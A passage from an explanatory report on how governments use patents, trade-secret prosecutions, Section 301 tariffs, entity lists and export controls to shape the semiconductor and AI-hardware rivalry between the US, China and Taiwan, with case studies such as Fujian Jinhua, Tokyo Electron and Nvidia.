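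Since 2018, the United States has responded to complaints about Chinese intellectual property practices with export bans and tariffs. Its ban on exports to Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned memory maker, kept a new factory from getting the equipment it needed. Its tariffs on Chinese chips have hardly affected AI accelerators, which mostly come from Taiwan. China now has similar laws, but it has relied on competition and national security law for its main actions against foreign chip companies, and it promised during trade talks to drop some of those actions.

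### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua set out in 2016 to make DRAM in China. It was building a factory but had no manufacturing process, so it paid UMC, the Taiwanese foundry, to develop one. UMC hired engineers from Micron's Taiwanese business. Micron accused them of taking its trade secrets to UMC, and in December 2017 sued UMC and Jinhua in California.

UMC and Jinhua responded in January 2018 by suing Micron in Fuzhou, the capital of Jinhua's home province, for patent infringement. On 3 July 2018 the Fuzhou court ordered Micron's Chinese subsidiaries to stop selling 26 products, including memory modules and solid-state drives, while the case continued. Micron said the affected products brought in slightly more than 1% of its annual revenue.

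Three days before the first US tariffs on China took effect, a state-owned Chinese company helped win a sales ban against an American competitor in a local court. The timing made many Americans suspect retaliation. But UMC, a private Taiwanese company, was also a plaintiff, and companies sued over trade secrets often countersue over patents.

On 29 October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the department cited a risk that Jinhua would take part in activities "contrary to the national security interests of the US". The department argued that Jinhua's new DRAM, probably made with American technology, would threaten the long-term survival of American companies that supplied memory for military systems.

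Three days later the Justice Department announced an indictment charging Jinhua, UMC and three individuals with stealing Micron's trade secrets. The case was part of the department's "China Initiative" against corporate espionage, which it later disbanded (Daily Journal, *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*, 2024).

By then the Entity listing had already caused most of the harm to Jinhua. A DRAM factory needs American machines, and American engineers to install and service them. After the listing, the engineers left, UMC suspended the joint project, and Jinhua's plan for mass production stalled.

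UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in October 2020, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. Micron settled with UMC in 2021 and with Jinhua in December 2023. Jinhua still faced the criminal charges, and on 27 February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney found it not guilty after a non-jury trial, according to Reuters' *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations* (2024). Prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data.

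### Was it right to act before the trial?

Jinhua was acquitted because prosecutors could not prove its own guilt beyond reasonable doubt, although UMC had admitted to theft from Micron. To put a company on the Entity List, the government needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company poses a significant risk to American security or foreign policy. Jinhua's listing is therefore legally compatible with its acquittal.

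There was a practical argument for acting early. The verdict came more than five years after the listing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. If Washington had waited, Jinhua could have spent those years selling DRAM made with a process that its partner had partly stolen. An American court could have awarded Micron damages, but Micron would have struggled to collect them from a company whose assets were in China, and the court could not have closed a Chinese factory.

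The case against putting Jinhua on the Entity List before trial is that the US government had no way to undo the harm if it turned out to be wrong. An acquittal does not take a company off the list, because a committee of government departments decides on removal separately. Jinhua also lost its suppliers before it had a chance to answer the evidence. The government could have asked a court to temporarily ban imports or sales of the disputed memory chips, which would have protected Micron's American market and let a judge look at the evidence first. But a ban would not have stopped Jinhua from selling in China, which was probably what worried Washington most.

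The allegation of theft probably made Jinhua a target, even though the Commerce Department's official reason was mainly to protect American suppliers. That reasoning would have applied to any new Chinese DRAM maker that used American equipment, but Washington did not list CXMT, another Chinese company that was then building a DRAM factory.

American prosecutors have had more success against individuals. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, stole files about the company's AI chips and the software that connects them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty*, prosecutors charged him with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, and a jury convicted him. But jailing an engineer does nothing to a company that may already have the files.

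Congress has since made it easier to punish companies without a trial. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023 tells the president to sanction foreign companies and people that the president finds knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. On 19 October 2026 the US government extended its use of the act to more Chinese technology companies and organisations, according to the *Global Times* article *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings* (Hu and Liu, 2026). The Chinese analysts it quotes see such measures as part of an effort to hold back China's technology, with security as the excuse.

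### How Section 301 works

The Entity List and the 2023 act both target particular companies. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the government respond to a foreign country's policies with tariffs on that country's goods. The US Trade Representative (USTR), the official who also reviews the ITC's import bans, runs the process:

1. A company can petition for an investigation, or USTR can start one itself, as it did in the two main cases about Chinese technology.
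2. USTR asks the foreign government for consultations.
3. Companies and other interested parties send comments, and USTR usually holds a hearing.
4. Within 12 months, USTR decides whether the foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce.
5. If it is, USTR can impose tariffs or other restrictions on the country's goods, or fees on its services. The president may direct what it does.
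6. The measure ends after four years unless an American industry that benefits from it asks for it to continue.

Under Section 301, the Office of the US Trade Representative brings the accusation, decides whether it is true and chooses the penalty. In a patent case at the US International Trade Commission (ITC), by contrast, the patent owner has to persuade a judge, and any import ban covers only goods that infringe. Section 301 tariffs can hit goods from a factory that has never copied anything, because they respond to its government's policies.

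The Special 301 Report, which is distinct from Section 301, is an annual review of how well other countries protect intellectual property. The 2026 edition, released on 30 April, kept China on its Priority Watch List, according to China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026). Being on that list does not by itself lead to tariffs.

### The 2018 tariffs

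USTR opened its investigation of China's technology policies on 24 August 2017 and published its findings in the spring of 2018. It accused China of four practices:

- pressing foreign companies to hand technology to Chinese partners in return for access to the market
- imposing licensing rules that put foreign owners of technology at a disadvantage
- directing and financing the purchase of foreign companies for their technology
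- supporting the hacking of American companies to steal trade secrets.

China replied that foreign companies had transferred their technology voluntarily, under ordinary contracts, because they wanted to do business in China. The dispute is partly about the word "voluntarily", because a company that may enter a market only through a joint venture can refuse only by giving up that market.

The US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed a 25% tariff on Chinese goods worth about $50 billion a year. It imposed the tariff in two stages, on $34 billion of goods from 6 July 2018 and on another $16 billion from 23 August 2018, according to USTR's *Initiation of Second Four-Year Review Process* (2026). The second stage included semiconductors. USTR later added more goods, and it raised the tariff on Chinese chips to 50% in January 2025.

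China complained to the WTO, and in September 2020 a panel ruled that some of the tariffs broke WTO rules. The United States had argued that the tariffs were necessary to protect "public morals", including the principle that theft is wrong. The panel thought this could be a legitimate aim, but that the United States had not shown how taxing the chosen products served it. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had already stopped working, so the ruling never became binding.

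In 2019 Beijing dropped several of the licensing rules that USTR had criticised, and in January 2020 it signed a "Phase One" trade agreement that promised better protection for trade secrets and an end to forced technology transfer. Washington kept most of the tariffs. In October 2025 USTR opened a new investigation into whether China had kept its Phase One promises, according to Steptoe's *USTR Initiates Second Four-Year Review of Section 301 China Technology Transfer Tariffs*.

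The 2018 tariffs came up for renewal again in 2026. USTR received requests to continue the July 2018 measure from 68 American producers and 18 trade associations, and requests to continue the August measure from 57 producers and 19 associations. These requests keep both measures in force while USTR carries out a fuller review and considers changes, as IANS's *US keeps China trade actions in place* (2026) reported in October.

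A single request would have been enough to continue the tariffs. The companies that requested this said China's practices had persisted, but they also credited the tariffs with expanding American production and bringing factories back to the United States. A tariff that began as a penalty for unfair technology policies can therefore continue mainly because it protects American manufacturers, who have reason to request it whether or not China has changed those policies.

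USTR can also soften the tariffs without ending them by excluding certain products from the extra duty. After President Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a trade deal in the autumn of 2025, USTR (2025) extended 178 of these exclusions to 10 November 2026. It has since extended them again, to 9 January 2027, according to an update to *USTR Extends Certain Exclusions from China Section 301 Tariffs* (Walczyk, 2025). The extensions are short, so importers depend on the state of the talks.

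### The case against China's chip industry

On 23 December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration, USTR opened a Section 301 investigation of Chinese semiconductors. It focused on chips made with older processes, which are common in cars, medical devices and weapons. China declined to hold consultations under Section 301.

A year later, the Trump administration ruled against China. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) calls China's policy unreasonable because the Chinese state exerts "extraordinary control" over its chip companies, supports them in ways that ignore market forces, and makes other countries dependent on Chinese supplies. The notice lists "forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft" as only one of several unfair advantages, along with subsidies, closed markets and low wages.

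The notice has much more detail about China's industrial plans than about theft. It cites more than 100 national and local plans for semiconductors over 25 years, with over 170 numerical targets. The last published targets were 80% of China's market and 56% of the international one. The notice does not name any stolen design or any company that used one. Intellectual property was the main complaint in 2018, but by 2025 it was a supporting argument in a case about industrial policy.

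Chinese chips now face two separate Section 301 tariffs, and USTR has proposed a further set of duties on Chinese goods:

| Complaint | Extra duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer (2018) | 50% on chips | In force, under review |
| Chip industry policy (2025) | 0% on chips until 23 June 2027, then a rate not yet set | In force at 0% |
| Excess manufacturing capacity (2026) | 15% to 20% for 14 economies, including China | Proposed |

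The chip tariffs from the two cases are added together. An importer that pays $100 for Chinese chips owes a $50 tariff under the 2018 case. If USTR chose a rate of 25% in the second case, the total tariff would rise to $75.

USTR has to announce the new tariff rate by 24 May 2027, though it can change the timetable, according to Mondaq's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors*. Leaving the rate blank gives Washington something to bargain with. In *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin expected Trump to set the rate based on what happened when the trade truce with China ran out. Zawya's *US delays announcement of China chip tariffs until 2027* reported that China's embassy in Washington opposed any tariffs.

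Washington now uses Section 301 widely, including in disputes unrelated to intellectual property, such as the excess-capacity case. USTR (2026) ruled in November that 14 economies produce more manufactured goods than markets would support. Washington proposed the duties a week after Trump and Xi met, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

These tariffs have had little effect on AI hardware. The 2025 notice covers processors and memory of any generation, because the customs codes it uses do not separate old chips from new ones. But it applies only to products of China, whereas TSMC makes most accelerators in Taiwan and most HBM comes from South Korean companies. The codes also leave out finished products such as phones and servers, so this duty does not apply to a Chinese chip inside one of them.

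In *Section 301 Tariffs and China* (2026), Kennedy and Reade of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington argue that the new Section 301 tariffs face legal hurdles, have not had the intended economic results, and make it harder for the United States and its allies to respond together to China's practices. A joint response matters for chips because Washington needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to restrict the same exports as it does. Several of them have had to worry about American tariffs on their own goods.

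### Taiwan's case against Tokyo Electron

Governments on good terms also use national security law to protect trade secrets from each other's companies. In April 2026 a court in Taiwan convicted the local subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, in a case over TSMC's trade secrets.

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to punish the theft of "national core critical technologies" more heavily. These include the technology for manufacturing chips below 14 nanometres and the gases, chemicals and equipment it requires. The law covers secrets intended for use in any foreign country, so prosecutors do not need to show a connection to China.

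Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he joined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues how etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into wafers, performed at TSMC. He wanted his new employer to win orders for TSMC's most advanced processes. The court found that he had arranged for confidential files to be photographed four times. He had also received files from Chen Wei-chieh, a TSMC engineer who had accessed information about the company's 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, according to Bruyas (2026), in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*.

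TSMC noticed unusual access to its files and filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors indicted Chen and others that August. On 27 April 2026 the court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three TSMC engineers to between two and six years. A Tokyo Electron employee who had deleted evidence got a suspended sentence of ten months.

The court also convicted the Tokyo Electron subsidiary, the first company convicted under the amended act, and fined it NT$150 million (about $4.8 million). It suspended the fine for three years on condition that the subsidiary pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. Tokyo Electron said that neither it nor the subsidiary had been involved as an organisation, though it accepted the court's finding of poor supervision. The subsidiary did not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*).

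Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last appeals on 30 July 2026, making the ten-year and six-year sentences final, according to 謝 (2026), *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*.

Taiwan changed the law for strategic reasons, and the court gave the danger to "national economic security" as one reason for the sentence. But the case began with a complaint from TSMC, and the motive for the theft was commercial. TSMC told the court that Tokyo Electron was a supplier, not a competitor, and that the secrets had not gone beyond the company and its Japanese parent. The two companies settled, and the court did not stop Tokyo Electron from selling machines in Taiwan.

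Taiwan treated Tokyo Electron very differently from how Washington had treated Jinhua. Investigators gathered evidence, a court heard the defendants, and the penalty was small enough for the company to carry on as before. This was easier because the suspects were in Taiwan and the company cooperated. Taiwan would have had far less power over a company with no staff or assets there.

A case more closely linked to state rivalry followed in July 2026, when prosecutors charged four other former TSMC employees with stealing chip technology to transfer it to China (Chen, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*).

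### China's regulations on foreign disputes

China's government complains that other countries use accusations about intellectual property to hold back Chinese companies. In March 2025 the State Council issued regulations, effective 1 May, on intellectual property disputes involving foreign parties. Their stated aims include protecting the lawful rights of Chinese citizens and organisations, and safeguarding the country's sovereignty, security and development interests.

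Much of the text directs officials to publish information about foreign law, warn companies about legal risks and help them find lawyers or mediators. This practical help is sensible for an exporter facing its first American patent complaint.

Other provisions give the government more control over foreign cases. Anyone who gathers evidence in China for use abroad must follow treaties and Chinese law. A company in China that sends documents to a foreign court must follow rules on state secrets, data security and technology exports. American patent suits usually require each side to hand over many internal documents, so in a case such as YMTC's against Micron, these rules could delay or block evidence about how a Chinese factory works.

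The regulations also let Chinese ministries retaliate under existing laws, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, if a foreign government uses an intellectual property dispute as a pretext to contain China or discriminate against Chinese companies. Nobody may carry out or help carry out that government's discriminatory measures, and a Chinese company harmed by them can sue anyone who does.

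The regulations do not define a "pretext", which leaves ministries wide discretion. An ordinary patent ruling, such as the American import ban on Innoscience's older power chips, would be hard to call discriminatory because the ITC applies the same law to companies from every country. Sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act are a more obvious target. A multinational that supplies a sanctioned Chinese company could be sued in China if it stopped and penalized in the United States if it continued.

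Beijing's power to retaliate has so far mattered mainly as a threat. When it has acted against foreign chip companies, it has used other laws.

### Competition cases against Qualcomm and Nvidia

China's first big competition case against an American chip company was about patents. Qualcomm owns many patents essential to mobile phone standards and also sells phone chips. In February 2015 China's planning agency fined it 6.09 billion yuan, then about $975 million, for abusing this position. The agency objected that Qualcomm charged for expired patents, demanded free licences to its customers' patents in return, and made buyers of its chips accept unfair licence terms.

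Qualcomm paid the fine and changed its terms for phones sold in China, where it would calculate its royalty on 65% of the phone's price instead of the full price. At a 5% royalty, the payment on a $200 phone would fall from $10 to $6.50. The case helped Chinese phone makers, but competition authorities in South Korea and Europe also acted against Qualcomm in those years, so China's complaint had some basis.

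The more recent cases have less to do with intellectual property than with trade talks. On 10 October 2025 China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, began investigating Qualcomm for buying Autotalks, an Israeli designer of chips that let cars exchange data, without notifying the regulator. The regulator said it had told Qualcomm in 2024 to submit the deal for review. Failing to report a merger is an ordinary offence under competition law, but the announcement came in a week when Beijing and Washington were both escalating their trade dispute.

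In 2020 China's antitrust regulator let Nvidia buy Mellanox, which makes InfiniBand equipment for connecting servers. In return, Nvidia promised to keep supplying its AI accelerators and Mellanox's products to Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, and to keep them compatible with other companies' products. Nvidia's promise covered the supply of hardware, whereas a patent owner's FRAND promise covers licences.

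American export controls later stopped Nvidia from selling its best accelerators in China. In December 2024, a week after Washington tightened those controls, the Chinese regulator opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had broken competition law and the Mellanox conditions. On 15 September 2025, while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had done so, but did not explain how. Nvidia said it complied with the law.

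If the complaint was that Nvidia had stopped supplying its best chips, the company could not have satisfied both governments, because American law forbade what its promise in China required. The regulator may have objected to something else, such as tying one product to another. The lack of detail made the finding more useful in a negotiation, because Beijing could later settle for a small fine or demand major changes.

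According to the White House's 1 November 2025 summary of the trade deal, China agreed to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain. Neither of the two cases had led to a fine by then, and neither reduced anyone's supply of accelerators. Competition authorities settle cases but do not usually drop them as part of a trade agreement, so the promise is good evidence that Beijing was using the investigations as leverage.

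### TechInsights and the unreliable entity list

TechInsights, a Canadian company, takes chips apart to find out who made them and how. Patent owners buy its analyses to look for infringement, and journalists and governments use them to follow China's progress. In 2023 it showed that a new Huawei phone contained a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading foundry. A year later it found a chip made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI accelerators, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

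On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry put TechInsights and its subsidiaries on the unreliable entity list. Under rules from September 2020, the ministry can list foreign companies that it believes endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or discriminate against Chinese businesses. The listing barred TechInsights from trading with China and investing there. It also barred people and organisations in China from dealing with the company, and in particular from giving it data.

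The ministry listed 14 foreign organisations that day. It accused them variously of cooperating militarily with Taiwan, making hostile remarks about China, and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. The last charge fits TechInsights best, because its findings about Huawei had embarrassed Chinese suppliers and given Washington reasons to tighten its controls.

Beijing punished TechInsights for publishing information, not for infringement. Reverse engineering a chip bought on the open market is generally legal in China and elsewhere, and patent owners depend on it to prove their cases. TechInsights can still buy Chinese phones and servers outside China and examine them in its own laboratories. But it has lost Chinese customers and contacts, and other analysts now have a reason to be careful about what they publish.

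The trade deal three weeks later did not clearly help TechInsights, which is Canadian. The White House said China would suspend or remove measures, including listings, against American companies.

### Measures that China has prepared

China has a procedure similar to Section 301. Its commerce ministry can investigate foreign "trade barriers" and then seek talks, go to the WTO or take other measures. It opened two such investigations of American policies on 27 March 2026, the same month that Washington began the excess-capacity investigations.

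One of the Chinese investigations covers measures that disrupt supply chains, such as American limits on high-tech exports to China, and the other covers trade in green products. The ministry thinks some of these policies may break WTO rules. It has extended both investigations to 27 December 2026, citing their complexity, according to Xinhua's *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27* (2026). Neither has led to penalties so far.

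Beijing has also proposed to restrict exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry published draft controls on 23 technologies, including some for AI models, agents and the computer clusters that run them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt.

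The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The exemptions partly support this, since much of China's influence in AI comes from models that anyone can download. The draft would affect know-how that companies have kept to themselves, such as methods for making thousands of Huawei processors work together.

China's rules on technology exports cover selling or licensing patents to foreign companies, sharing trade secrets with them, and providing them with technical services. In August 2020 China added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, while Washington was trying to force ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's permission to include its algorithm in a sale.

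The 2026 controls are still a draft, but according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list comes into force. The government can therefore see which Chinese companies are sharing AI technology abroad, and with whom, before it decides what to forbid, though registration does not stop a transfer.

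## How much leverage do patents give compared with export controls?

Export controls usually give a government more power over AI hardware than patents do, because chipmakers depend on foreign machines, software and memory, and a government can stop those deliveries at once. Micron sued Fujian Jinhua over trade secrets in 2017 and settled six years later. Long before the settlement, the US government had stalled Jinhua's factory by cutting off its American suppliers. Patents work more slowly and mostly lead to payments. But they can outlast several changes of export policy, and a president cannot trade away a private company's patents at a summit.

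| | Patents | US export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The country or region that granted the patent | American goods and technology anywhere, and many foreign products that depend on them |
| Who decides | A court or trade agency, after the owner brings a case | The Commerce Department, sometimes under orders from elsewhere in the government |
| Speed | Often more than a year | Can be immediate |
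| Duration | Generally 20 years from filing | Until the government changes the rule |
| Ways to comply | Take a licence, redesign the product or get the patent cancelled | Get an export licence, sell a weaker product or find a supplier outside the rules |
| Cost of using it | Legal fees, and a risk of countersuits or of losing the patent | Lost sales for domestic companies, and retaliation |

### Reaching a factory abroad

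American export rules can apply in other countries, mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US government control some goods that foreign companies make outside the United States. *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets two conditions. The product must come directly from certain American software or technology, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. It must also be going to a place, user or use that the rule covers.

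A memory stack from a South Korean factory can meet the first condition because the factory uses American machines, even if no American company holds a patent on the memory. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei. In December 2024 it added controls on HBM exports to China, which also affected South Korean companies operating there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

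According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the controls also require a licence to send advanced AI hardware to a company headquartered in China, even if the company will use it in another country.

By contrast, a patent owner's patent control over a chip ends when it sells the chip. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled that a sale by the patent owner, in the US or abroad, exhausts its US patent rights in that item. If a Malaysian data centre buys Nvidia's accelerators, Nvidia cannot use those rights to stop the data centre from renting them to a Chinese company.

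The US rule of 19 November 2026 covers this kind of rental. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced accelerators to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

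### Who decides, and how quickly?

The November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for publication, and the public can comment only afterwards. TSMC's patent dispute at the ITC, by comparison, lasted 17 months and ended without a ruling on infringement. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company that objects generally has to lobby or apply for a licence.

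Export policy can change just as quickly for political reasons. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), citing CNN, reports that the Commerce Department had resisted new restrictions for some time. Commerce also enforces them, so the rule's effect depends partly on a department that did not want it.

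A government can use this flexibility in negotiations. In August 2025 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China on terms that would give it 15% of the proceeds. This resembles a patent royalty, except that the government did not own the invention. The Congressional Research Service notes that US law bars BIS from charging fees for export licences and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

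In January 2026 the government went further. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the agency's presumption against licensing sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China and introduced case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register include independent laboratory tests of every shipment and checks on who will use the chips remotely.

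Companies can also avoid export controls by changing their products, much as Innoscience redesigned its transistors to avoid a patent ban. After Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 to China in 2022, the company sold a version there called the A800, whose link to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Washington restricted the A800 a year later, but a patent owner cannot broaden its claims whenever a competitor finds a way around them.

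### A Chinese accelerator in a Chinese data centre

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI accelerator, a Chinese foundry makes it, and a Chinese cloud company installs it in China. An American competitor believes the chip uses its patented method of moving data between processor cores.

A US patent has no force in China, so the competitor needs a Chinese patent on the same invention. If it did not apply in time, it cannot get one now, because its own published US patent means the invention is no longer new.

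If the patent owner has a Chinese patent, it can sue in a Chinese court, but it must prove what happens inside a chip that it may struggle to obtain. Chinese courts usually ban infringing products, but under guidance from 2016 they can order payment instead if a ban would harm the national or public interest. A judge could easily decide that a ban on AI chips would. A foreign owner can win in China, where the patent office upheld an American company's patents against Innoscience. But in this case the owner would most likely receive a royalty, and the cloud company would keep its accelerators.

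Washington cannot cancel the sale either, but it can make the next batch harder to produce. It can deny the foundry American machines and the designer American software, and it can deny both HBM from South Korea. It can also stop TSMC from making the chip if the Chinese foundry is not good enough. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators would violate US export controls, because it believed Huawei had developed them in breach of the rules. A Chinese cloud company with no American business might ignore this warning, but a multinational bank probably would not.

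These controls have large gaps. Huawei used other design companies as intermediaries to get Ascend chips made at TSMC. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service noted that CXMT, which leads China's efforts to make HBM, was still not on the Entity List and could buy American equipment. Chinese companies also stockpiled chips and machines before new rules took effect. Export controls therefore limit the number and quality of accelerators China can make, but don't stop production.

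### A Chinese patent owner in an American court

Suppose the same Chinese company owns US patents and sues an American chipmaker in Texas. It can do this even if it is on the Entity List, as YMTC's suits against Micron show. If it wins, the court can award damages. The chipmaker can normally pay them because the Entity List restricts exports to listed companies, not payments to them.

Stopping the American chips would be much harder, because a company with hardly any American business would struggle to meet the tests for an injunction or an exclusion order. US law also prevents patent owners from blocking products made or used for the federal government with its authorisation. Owners can only claim compensation, so a Chinese company could not use a patent to keep accelerators out of a Pentagon data centre.

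The Chinese company might do better to sue where the chips are made. A Taiwanese patent covers manufacturing in Taiwan, including chips that TSMC exports, so a ban there could interrupt supply to Nvidia's customers worldwide. Because so few places make advanced chips, a patent in one of them can have effects well outside that country. But the owner would have to win in a Taiwanese court, and Taiwan's government would have strong reason to seek a way to keep TSMC's factories running.

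A Chinese court could ban an American company's products in China, as a Fuzhou court did with some of Micron's in 2018. This threat is weaker for AI accelerators, because Washington has already restricted their sale to China. Beijing's controls on rare earths and other materials give it more leverage over American chip companies than patents do, as the dispute over chip-design software showed.

### When a government stops a private licence

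Companies own design IP and design software and sell licences to use them, but governments can forbid a licence even when the supplier and the customer both want the deal and neither has infringed anything.

Export controls can block a sale without an official refusal. In December 2022, Alibaba could not buy Arm's most powerful processor cores for servers, the Neoverse V series, because Arm had concluded that the American and British governments would not approve the export, according to a Reuters summary of a *Financial Times* report, published on the news site Rappler.

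In its report for the year to March 2025, Arm wrote that its Neoverse V processors still needed American and British licences for export to China, and that neither government had a set deadline for answering applications. Arm sold Chinese customers less powerful cores instead. It said the restriction had not materially affected its business, which got 19% of its revenue from China. Chinese chip designers, however, had to use weaker cores or develop their own.

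In 2026 Arm began selling a finished server processor, the AGI CPU, alongside its designs. It can sell this chip in China even though it cannot license the Neoverse V design there. Tom's Hardware explains that a licence would give a Chinese chip designer advanced know-how that a finished product does not. Caixin's *Arm Lands Lenovo, ByteDance Unit as First China Customers for AGI Chip* (2026) reports that Lenovo and ByteDance's cloud business were the first Chinese buyers.

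Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, doubts that Washington could easily ban AI CPUs. "They would have to limit everything," he said, according to The Standard's *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*. Haas has an obvious interest in saying so, but general-purpose processors have many more everyday uses than AI accelerators. China can currently buy good processors, but not the designs that could help its own companies learn to make better ones.

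Chip-design software gives Washington even more leverage. Engineers use it to arrange billions of transistors, simulate how they will behave and check that a foundry can make the chip. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence and Germany's Siemens together have more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

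On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply this software if anyone involved in the transaction was in China. The restriction also covered Chinese "military end users" in other countries, according to a company filing that TipRanks reproduced. Siemens received a letter with the same date, and Synopsys received one on 29 May. Siemens's software came under American rules even though the company is German-owned.

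The companies cut off Chinese customers. On 2 July BIS withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect, 40 days after the first letters. Synopsys (2025) said it was working to restore access. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) describes the reversal as part of an agreement in which both countries eased restrictions. China had agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed.

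The restrictions were plainly state strategy, and for a few weeks they changed who could get the tools for designing AI chips, even though the companies' copyrights and patents had not changed. Washington could cut off the companies' customers because design software needs regular updates and software keys, the codes that unlock it. BIS had clarified its controls on such keys in December 2024. The restrictions were too brief to stop many chip projects, but they gave Chinese designers a good reason to try domestic suppliers such as Empyrean, which can make later restrictions less effective.

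### Who owns the patents?

Comparing countries' patents on AI hardware requires deciding which patents to count, which is easiest for packaging. In 2023 Reuters reported that TSMC held 2,946 patents on advanced packaging, Samsung 2,404 and Intel 1,434, according to the data company LexisNexis. These were the three largest portfolios, and none belonged to a Chinese company.

Patents on HBM and accelerators are harder to count because each product combines many technologies. A patent that matters for HBM might cover bonding, cooling or memory circuits and never mention HBM, and an accelerator patent may look like any other processor patent. Different search terms can therefore produce quite different national rankings from the same databases.

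Chinese applicants filed about 1.8 million of the world's 3.7 million patent applications in 2024, according to WIPO, while American applicants filed about 500,000. These totals cover every field from medicines to furniture, and they overstate China's power over foreign companies for several reasons.

The most important limit on a patent's leverage is that it applies only where it was granted. Chinese applicants file more than nine in ten of their applications in China, while American applicants file about half of theirs abroad. A patent that exists only in China cannot stop TSMC from making a chip in Taiwan or Amazon from using it in Virginia. Anyone outside China may use the published invention for free, unless another patent covers it.

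Chinese policy has also encouraged companies to file patents of little value. Local governments paid companies and universities for applications, and patents could help companies qualify for a lower tax rate. In 2021 China's patent office ordered an end to payments for applications and told local governments to phase out their remaining patent subsidies by 2025. Patents that resulted from these incentives stay in force until they expire or their owners stop paying the renewal fees.

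Some patents are also too narrow to matter. A product infringes a claim only if it has every feature that the claim lists. A claim to any memory stack whose layers are joined without solder could cover many companies' products. If the claim also required a particular copper alloy and layer thickness, a competitor could avoid it by changing either one. A patent with the broad claim and a patent with the narrow one would count equally in a national total.

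A better comparison would count inventions whose owners have kept patents in force in several major markets, including Taiwan and South Korea. It would still leave out trade secrets and could not show which patents would survive a challenge. A large portfolio also does not guarantee a stronger bargaining position. In 2026 Samsung and Micron each agreed to pay Netlist, a far smaller company, hundreds of millions of dollars for a five-year licence.

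### Will China's patents give it bargaining power?

Shristi argues that a country needs to own patents on important technologies to have "true geopolitical leverage". Shristi cites chip-design software and ASML's lithography machines as examples of legally protected tools that shape the whole supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips.

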